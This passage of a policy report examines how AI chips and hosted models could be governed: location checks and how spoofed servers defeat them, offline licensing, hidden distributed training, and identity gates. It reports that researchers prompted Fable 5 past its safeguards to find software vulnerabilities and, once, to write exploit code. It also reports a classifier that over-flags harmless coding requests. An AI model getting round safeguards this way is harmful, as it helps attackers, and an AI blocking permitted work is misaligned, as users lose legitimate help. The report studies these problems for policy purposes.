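A smuggler could also take over a landmark server and have it report a false time to make a chip in China appear to be elsewhere. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the servers was enough to shift an estimated location by about 700 km. The risk is greater for servers in a country whose government wants the check to fail. Requiring several servers run by different operators to agree would make such an attack harder, but it would take a larger network.

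### What it would cost

IAPS first estimated in 2024 that a system limited to catching smuggled chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed a few dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures extremely tentative.

IAPS's later estimate is much higher. Transformer reports that IAPS expected 100 to 500 servers to be necessary, at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the one-off firmware update would add less than $1 million. Renting existing servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might reduce the cost.

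Even the highest of these estimates, $12.5 million a year, is small for the industry. Spread over the 100,000 chips that now run Nvidia's tool, it comes to $125 per chip per year, and these chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The total is also less than a quarter of the roughly $55 million that BIS had for export enforcement in 2025. None of the estimates includes the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up when a chip failed the check.

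Researchers disagree about how long a full system would take to develop. One IAPS estimate, also reported by Transformer, was as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years, and rates locating chips by signal timing as highly feasible but relatively imprecise. Nvidia's progress since then supports the shorter estimate for a software check on cooperative customers. A version that could resist physical attack might need new chips, which take years to design.

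### Inspections, video and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compared timing with other ways to confirm where chips are. The table gives their ratings.

| Method | In use already? | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's site or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of export documents | Similar methods are | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Similar methods are | Medium | Relatively invasive, for installation only |
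| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Similar methods are | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | No | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing check | No | High | Not invasive |

The two researchers based the ratings on their judgment, not on tests. "High" means that a method is difficult for shell companies, professional smugglers and well-funded state-linked groups to evade. That seems fair for shell companies and smugglers, but it seems generous for timing when the evader is linked to a state, because the same paper and IAPS describe possible attacks on keys and landmark servers.

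On-site inspections are expensive and may not detect fakes. In the Super Micro case, dummy servers allegedly fooled people who saw them in person. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using attestation during inspections too. An inspector could ask a working chip to sign a challenge on the spot and would not have to trust the label on its case.

Video is cheaper but easier to fake, because AI can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre. An auditor can counter this with unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can hold secret keys that prove which device recorded the footage, and each can be placed in view of another camera that would record any tampering. These measures make faking harder, but the equipment is still inside a building that belongs to the party being checked.

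Under a random return request, BIS or an auditor would choose chips by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056), so removing a few more would cause little disruption. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise replicas.

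Random selection works well when a large share of the chips is missing. Suppose the roughly 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's inventory did not find had left Megaspeed's sites. About 63% of the total would have remained, so the chance that ten randomly selected chips would all still be in place is 0.63 to the power of ten, or about 1%. Small losses are much harder to find this way. If only 1% of the chips were missing, it would take about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them. A timing check, by contrast, can cover every connected chip every day.

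*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that CSET's researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. Sending chips in by post and video inspections both fell short on security. The two groups therefore agree about physical inspections, timing and the weakness of video, but disagree about sending chips in. The disagreement probably depends on how well embassy staff could spot a swapped serial number, which nobody has tested.

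CSET also compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with a range of assumptions. Timing checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, although a simulation cannot establish how real smugglers would respond. CSET still said that timing checks had serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up.

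Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination, with timing as the first line of detection, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports and unexplained results. As a warning, they cite early nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Nvidia is also combining methods. It is requiring foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence and plans physical checks at their sites, as Udinmwen reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

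## Could a chip limit what it is used for?

A location check can show that a chip has probably gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Several proposals would make a chip slow down, shut off or disconnect from other chips when its owner breaks a rule. Engineers have built parts of these designs for other purposes, but no AI chip on sale has a complete one.

### A permit that runs out

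Offline licensing works like a prepaid electricity meter. The owner loads a digital permit for a set amount of computation. The chip counts down as it works, then slows or stops when the permit runs out, until the owner loads another. The owner can load permits without an internet connection, so a chip kept offline to avoid a location check would still use up its permit.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how the chip would check that a permit is valid. The manufacturer stores a device number and the licensing authority's public key in memory that the owner cannot change. The authority writes a permit that names the device, carries a serial number and states an amount of work, then signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature to rule out forgeries and the device number to prevent one permit from unlocking many chips. It also rejects any permit with a lower serial number than the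 last one it used, which stops the owner from reloading old ones.

The meter could count operations, energy or data moved to memory. James Petrie, who has published a detailed design, prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. They are easy to count and fairly hard to falsify. For a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a permit for 30 days of continuous work would cover about 3.9 quadrillion cycles.

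Ansari summarises a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its permit expires. A training job with a month left to run would then take more than eight years. Short permits limit what a thief can get out of a stolen chip, but they make honest owners depend on frequent renewals.

Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra functions in processors they have bought. That shows the licensing part can work commercially, but an export control would face more determined attackers. An owner who makes the meter miscount or disables the slowdown no longer needs a permit. To counter this, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip, each controlling circuits that the chip needs. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80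 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small switches would have room for defences against an attacker who reads secrets from the chip's power use or disrupts it with voltage spikes.

### Adding up the work of many chips

Meters would also be useful without an off-switch. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 regulates developers that use more than 10^26. Regulators mostly rely on the companies' own figures. If chips signed a record of their meter readings, an auditor could check that the figures came from real hardware.

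One chip's record would reveal little. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that rate, it would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of them would take about a month. An auditor would therefore have to collect records from every chip, add them up and establish which chips were used for the same model. An owner who left a few thousand chips out of the declaration could keep the declared total under the threshold.

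The H100's existing counters are the cheapest starting point, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. They could still be good enough for a cloud company that cooperates with its regulator.

### Limits on connecting chips

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data at very high speed. A "fixed set" would let a group of chips communicate freely with each other but only slowly with anything outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips whose outside connection could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger updates that training produces. With an "adjustable cap", each chip would instead check the identity of other chips and communicate with only a permitted number of them, and a regulator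 could later change that number.

The H100 can encrypt traffic between itself and the server's ordinary processor, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that encrypting the fast links between AI chips would take additional hardware. Chipmakers have their own reason to add it, since it would protect models from theft. A licensing authority could then limit a cluster's size by limiting the encryption keys. Restricting the external network equipment instead would be easier, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody rewired it.

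Hardware failures make a fixed set of chips harder to maintain. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or almost eight a day. The set would need a secure way to accept replacements, and an evader would try to use the same route to add extra chips. An evader might also need to break the controls on only a few chips, which could then pass data between sets. With offline licensing, the evader would have to break the controls on every chip separately.

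### Rules that can change after the sale

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a second, trusted processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure to monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip. The parties to an agreement could load new rules without replacing the hardware. The processor could count operations, record which data a developer used, or hold back a large training run until several governments had approved it. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

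All of the chip's traffic would pass through the second processor, and Ansari found no published measurement of how much that would slow the chip down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version that attaches to the network cables instead. It would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the job the owner had declared. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

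| Control | On current chips | Possible with new firmware or add-on equipment | Needs new chip hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Signed firmware, device keys, usage counters | A basic permit check on chips with suitable firmware | Off-switches and meters that resist physical attack |
| Metering | Counters for operations, memory use and power | Signed usage reports | Tamper-resistant meters |
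| Cluster limits | Encryption between an H100 and its server's processor | Limits in external network equipment | Encrypted links between AI chips |
| FlexHEG | None | A monitoring device on the network cables | A trusted processor sealed in with the chip |

### How long they would take

Ansari's taxonomy lists 20 mechanisms. Those that governments could use now, including cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export licences, are mostly for monitoring or supporting administrative enforcement. On-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches still need research. Ansari calls this a mismatch, because a treaty between rivals would depend most on these. A government can punish a domestic cloud company for filing false records but has no such power over another state.

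Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, give the main time estimate. They thought leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. If work began in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about one form of FlexHEG, saying engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. FlexHEG's own designers warned that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions might have to compromise on it. These are researchers' judgements rather than a chipmaker's production schedule, and both could be right if the early device were meant to stop companies rather than states.

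Delay could also reduce how much of the world's chip supply a rule for American designers would cover, if Chinese factories caught up before the hardware was ready.

### Why a forbidden computation is hard to recognise

A licence can stop a chip without any information about its work. A rule against a particular kind of work is much harder to enforce, because training a model and using it both consist largely of multiplying large grids of numbers. Classifiers that detect training in cooperative data centres rely on signs such as a steady load and regular traffic between chips. An owner who wants to hide training can add pointless calculations or change the timing of traffic. The computers training a model may also communicate infrequently. Those that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

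Developers can also stay below a threshold by dividing the work. In an example from RAND that Ansari cites, the 5.8 × 10^23 operations that trained the BLOOM model could appear as 58 jobs of 10^22. Developers could also train a large model, never release it, and distill it into a capable smaller one that falls under the limit. Additional training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training would not cover.

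An inspector could settle many of these questions by examining the code, the training data and the model's weights, but those are a company's most valuable secrets. Confidential computing partly solves this problem by running an agreed test in a protected area of the chip and revealing only the result. According to Ansari, the H100's version works on one chip at a time, while the largest training runs use thousands. Two rival states could also repeat part of a declared training run in a data centre that both trusted, but they would first have to build one.

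### Training across many small sites

Limits on clusters are based on the assumption that developers need large ones. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested that assumption in May 2026 by modelling a developer that hides its chips in many small sites. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the lowest reporting threshold Rahman found in any proposal. Each also has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Every site, or small group of sites, trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then compress their changes, exchange them and average the results.

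This wastes a lot of computation, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The model expresses the loss as

useful computation = operations performed × efficiency.

The developer would use 34 sites to reach 10^25 useful operations. At 37% efficiency, the sites would have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in total. The table shows the cheapest set-up for each threshold.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Sites | Hardware cost | Computation after adjusting for model quality |
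|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A proposed international agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column matters because small sites have little memory, so the developer trains a model that is too small for the amount of computation. At the top threshold, this model would be about as good as a well-designed one trained in one place with a fifth as much computation. That smaller amount is close to the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman's conclusion that hidden sites could match current frontier models therefore goes further than these figures support.

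The cost estimates also assume that the developer is willing to train for about two years. That is reasonable under the treaty Rahman has in mind, which would slow AI progress. Rahman calculates that at the current pace, any run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Finishing in that time would take more than five times as much hardware.

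The evidence is strongest for the lowest threshold. Covenant-72B, the largest published model trained this way, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. The 10^24 run would use about twice as many operations. The 10^26 run would use about 200 times as many, and Rahman acknowledges considerable uncertainty at that scale.

The study also shows how low a cluster limit would have to be. The limit of one gigabyte per second mentioned in BIS's request for comment is 80 times the speed of the connections in Rahman's model, so it would not stop this kind of training. At 10 megabits per second, the cost of reaching 10^25 operations rises from $31 million to $2.8 billion. A connection that slow might carry a model's written answers, but it would seriously restrict many lawful uses.

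Rahman recommends four measures, none of which restricts what a chip can compute: a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a reporting threshold for memory as well as computing power. Rahman thinks the register and location checks would be highly effective against private groups but only moderately effective against states. The memory threshold would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. More sites need more staff, any of whom might report the operation. Rahman does not recommend capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic, since evaders could get around both.

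### Chips already sold

Most of the proposed features cannot be added to chips already in use. Rahman says that offline licensing and fixed sets do not exist on current hardware, and that manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware. Even where an update is possible, someone has to install it, and a smuggler has no reason to. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

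Chips without the features accumulate while the features are being designed, but after a mandate, growing production would shrink those chips' share of the world's computing power. If total computing power doubled every year, chips sold before the mandate would provide about 6% of it four years later.

That could still be plenty for an evader. Rahman's 34 sites contain only 544 chips and the 4,706 sites contain about 75,000, while Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have already been smuggled to China. Developers can also combine different types of chip in one training run, so an evader could supplement new chips with old, unrestricted ones.

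### Foster's operating licence

Representative Bill Foster has wanted chips to require a licence since at least May 2025, when he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a valid export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He said the start-up check would be technically harder. In a talk that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he also proposed time-limited licences and international cooperation on them. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers tracking but does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

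In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The reported plan leaves open whether an unlicensed chip would fail to start or would only be kept off a network. A smuggler who trains models offline would lose nothing if the chip were only kept off a network.

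### The dispute over hard limits

Supporters of licensing exported chips can make a strong economic argument that expiring permits would reduce what smugglers can earn. Few buyers would pay one and a half times the normal price for a chip that will lose 99% of its performance within weeks. This would work even if BIS had nobody available to investigate, whereas a location check works by making smugglers more likely to be caught.

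Licensing might also allow more trade. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how exported chips are used, they might replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, which would bring American companies more revenue. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument but expect governments would need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want hard limits for a different reason. They fear that AI companies could lose control of a very powerful model, and think punishment after the event would come too late. Their proposed "pause button" would combine caps on computation, offline licences and fixed sets with export and production controls. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready and that a cap would have to be revised regularly as developers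 learn to do more with less computation.

Opponents argue that a working control could do harm. A lost key or a failed licence server could halt a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's, and an attacker who took over the licensing system could shut down chips on purpose. CSIS warns that even the milder Chip Security Act could erode foreign trust in American chips if lawmakers calibrate it badly. Limits on computation also affect lawful research, while a well-funded evader can avoid them by spreading its work over many sites.

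These objections are stronger against a cap on training than against export licensing. Enforcing an export licence only requires checking whether a chip's owner still has permission to use it, which a permit can show. Enforcing a cap on training requires adding up work across chips, companies and countries, which makes the cap easier to evade and harder to apply fairly. Offline licensing for chips sold to high-risk destinations is therefore the more practical proposal, provided that the hardware can resist tampering by its owner.

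O'Gara and colleagues suggest developing the tools now and letting governments decide later whether to use them. That would save years if a crisis came. But a dormant off-switch still gives attackers something to look for, and a later government could activate it for a purpose the buyers never accepted.

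## Can access to a model be limited to approved users?

An expired permit stops a chip no matter who is using it. A company that hosts a model can be more selective, because every request comes through an account it can open, restrict or close. But it is hard to know who is behind an account. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

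### How an identity gate works

Most online services ask new customers for little information. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked what cloud companies collected at sign-up. Practices varied, but providers normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Those details stop a barred user only if that user makes no effort to hide their identity.

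In a document check, the user photographs a passport or identity card, and often their own face, which software compares with the document. This catches people who invent a name, but not those who pay a stranger to pass the check and hand over the account. The check's usefulness also depends on which documents the provider accepts. A driving licence usually shows who somebody is but not their nationality. A foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States, and export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

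When the customer is a company, the provider needs to know who owns it. Avellar and Grunewald describe "enhanced" KYC checks, in which a seller uses specialised software to search corporate filings and other public records for links to restricted companies. Suppose an applicant in Singapore belongs to a holding company in Hong Kong, which belongs to a blacklisted Chinese manufacturer. Searching the filings could reveal this connection, which a search for the applicant's name alone would miss. The search would fail if the manufacturer had put the shares in the name of an unconnected person. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced checks as moderately effective, but warn that the checks cannot monitor customers after a sale.

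Payment and network signals help identify accounts that have the same owner. A user can disguise an internet address or borrow a bank card, so no single signal proves much. But if 200 accounts in different names use the same card and connect through the same server, they probably have one owner.

After log-in, the provider can still monitor how much an account is used, when and for what. A sudden change may mean that someone has stolen or resold the account. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies could also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, though they rate this check as weak. They rate audits of how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer more highly. Such an audit could flag, for example, a small accountancy firm that rents thousands of AI chips.

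A provider can combine these checks into tiers, requiring an email address for ordinary use and much stricter vetting for a model with fewer restrictions. How well this works depends heavily on the number of people in each tier. Suppose a model has 200 million users and the law bars 20,000 of them from using it. A check that catches 90% of the barred users and wrongly rejects 1% of the others would block 18,000 barred users and about 2 million permitted ones. If the provider had only 100 organisations to vet, it could investigate each one.

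### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

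The government acted quickly after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave no details of the security concern. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

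Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. The information providers usually hold would not have been a good substitute. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, so filtering by address would have let in a French engineer in Boston and shut out an American in Paris. A business account may serve thousands of employees, or an app with users of its own. Some customers also used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

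Anthropic also risked more by admitting one foreign user, which would break the order, than by excluding an American, which would only lose it business. It had 90 minutes to decide, so shutting everyone out was the safest way to comply.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. If their use of Fable 5 counted as a deemed export, an Indian citizen working in San Francisco needed a licence, just as a customer in Mumbai did.

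It is doubtful that remote access to a model counted as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that companies had relied for years on BIS's earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. The argument for covering staff is somewhat stronger than the one for covering customers, because an engineer who works on a model may handle its code and weights, while a customer sees only its answers.

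The Commerce Department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power, but says nobody had used these powers before to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. BIS's earlier controls on models covered their weights, not the models themselves.

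### How access came back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

This changed the test from nationality to membership of an approved organisation. A Canadian analyst at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but an American freelancer could not. This test is far easier to administer, because the government approves each organisation once and employers already know who works for them. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards.

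Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and that Fable 5 returned the next day. It was again available worldwide. Anthropic's published terms included no nationality check. The company had instead trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

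Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the department's decision to these commitments. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required Anthropic to get that approval.

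The government first restricted who could use Fable 5 and eventually accepted tighter limits on what the model would do. The second approach fitted the problem better because the bypass worked for any user, and a nationality check would not have stopped an American criminal from using it. Anthropic also found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order kept very little from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

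### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted access to a new model that same month without being ordered to. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations. On June 26, OpenAI released it to what it called a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It described this as a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks.

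| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before the government acted | General public | Small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| Government action | Licence required for any foreign person | Licence required for any foreign person | Request for a limited first release |
| First users afterwards | Users worldwide, from July 1 | Approved US organisations, after June 26 | Partners whose names OpenAI shared with the government |
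| Basis for admission | None beyond an ordinary account | Membership of an approved organisation | Membership of a selected organisation |

OpenAI's customers had an easier time than Anthropic's because none of them lost a tool they already relied on. OpenAI also had to vet only a small group, while the order Anthropic faced covered a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But a customer that OpenAI left off the list had no government order to challenge in court. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such cooperation is when a developer has just seen export controls imposed on a competitor.

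Companies have begun to prepare for another nationality order. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. With those checks in place, a future order could shut out foreigners without affecting Americans, which would make the order less disruptive but also easier to issue.

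### Identity checks for rented computing

The US government first planned identity checks for cloud customers, not for users of particular models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules for US providers of "infrastructure as a service", companies that rent out servers on which customers run their own software. Each provider would need a written programme for verifying foreign customers' identities. According to the National Law Review, the checks would also cover a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

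The proposal covered resellers because a foreign company might rent servers from an American provider and rent them out again without asking who its customers were. Investigators would then have only the reseller's name. The American provider would have to make its foreign resellers verify their own customers. Both would certify their compliance every year, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*.

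Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could order them to restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in a country where many customers misused American servers. A provider that followed approved security practices could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

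In 2021, some commenters had already said that skilled attackers would avoid any identity check, and others that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. ITIF, a think tank, supported the goal, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the measures would be ineffective, make American companies less competitive and create new privacy risks.

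The 2024 proposal has not become a working requirement. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted. The reports on AI training depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks depend on one from the end of his first term. In June 2026, two members of Congress still described cloud rental as a major loophole.

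Their Cloud Security Act takes a much lighter approach. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This legal protection would help a company that already suspects misuse, but it would not make other companies look for it.

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would go further by giving BIS clear authority over remote use. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition refers to an "item", not specifically to chips, so BIS might also apply it to a hosted model.

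Under the bill, no one would have to check a customer's identity unless BIS wrote a rule requiring it. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The definition includes access on a "negligent" basis, however, so a careless provider could face civil penalties once a rule existed. Criminal cases would require the same proof of intent as before.

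After the House vote in January, the Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists Senate passage as pending. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence against the June order, since Congress would have little need to grant BIS this authority if BIS already had it.

For now, some binding identity checks on cloud customers come through chip licences. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, for example, requires screening of remote users. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* notes that the exporter's list of those users must include any whose ultimate parent is in one of eight destinations, even if the users themselves are elsewhere. Under the November 2026 chip rule, it also matters where a data centre's customers have their headquarters. In both cases the government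 can refuse the next shipment of chips, which gives a foreign data centre a reason to check its customers properly.

### How users get past the gate

The front companies that chip smugglers use can be convincing. In the Super Micro case, a staged warehouse allegedly fooled people who visited in person. A cloud provider that checks a customer over the internet has much less information. Customers who lose access to their servers can also move quickly to new ones, as BIS noted in its 2024 proposal.

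Hosted models also attract evasion by companies that want to use their answers as training data. Distilling a model this way takes a very large number of answers, which a company can collect through many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business customer.

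According to Anthropic, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Closing a single account in such a network achieves little. Anthropic connected some of the accounts by combining signals that are weak individually, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But it identified the campaigns only after the developers had collected millions of answers.

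These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company competes with the developers it accused. In September 2026, three US security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict its use for building competing models. The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's account of a large problem, but it does not establish how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

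Lawmakers have so far proposed guidance instead of a required identity check. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Shared guidance could help because no developer can solve the problem alone. A reseller that loses its accounts with one company can open new ones with another.

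Stricter document checks would make 24,000 accounts more expensive to create, though every honest customer would have to pass them too. If each account required hiring a different person with a genuine passport for $50, the total would be $1.2 million. That might deter a small fraudster, but it might not deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training models.

### Vetted access in cybersecurity and biology

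Vetting works best when honest users benefit from it. A security engineer, for example, needs to find flaws in software before attackers do, and the public version of a model may refuse to help. Project Glasswing gives approved defenders a model with fewer restrictions. According to HSF Kramer, the early participants were a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and major technology companies, along with the US government.

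Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how limiting access to approved users works alongside a filter. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5, the public model, to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier release. It could do this partly because defenders with a serious need might get Mythos 5 instead. The classifier it added after the June order flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published how often this classifier blocked the Amazon technique but not how often it flagged harmless requests, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies the false alarms.

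OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for security work with fewer interruptions, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model had to apply separately. The program is open to a wider range of users than Glasswing, since freelancers can apply, but OpenAI can learn little about their intentions by checking identity documents.

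Biology raises a similar problem, because the knowledge that helps a laboratory study a virus may also help someone misuse it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a special access programme for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. Approved customers could get detailed answers about research with both helpful and harmful uses, but the model was still meant to block the most dangerous material, especially on weapons. Keeping that block makes sense, because an approved laboratory can still have a dishonest employee or lose a password.

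Approved users can also lose access suddenly. The June order cut off partners in Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start, along with everyone else. Approved American organisations waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, even though the complaint concerned Fable 5. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

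### Who pays for a narrower gate

Every identity check collects information that a thief or a government might want. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. This helps it investigate bypasses, but Anthropic says it has real drawbacks with customers. Adding passports and nationalities to those records would make a leak more harmful. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, raised "grave concerns" about the 2024 cloud proposal and its effects on users worldwide who value the privacy of their personal and business information.

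A provider can reduce this risk by having a separate company check the document and return only the answer the provider needs, such as "permanent resident" or "approved employee". The provider would then hold no copy of the passport. But the checking company would itself become an attractive target, and to detect resale, the provider would still need its own records of how people use the model.

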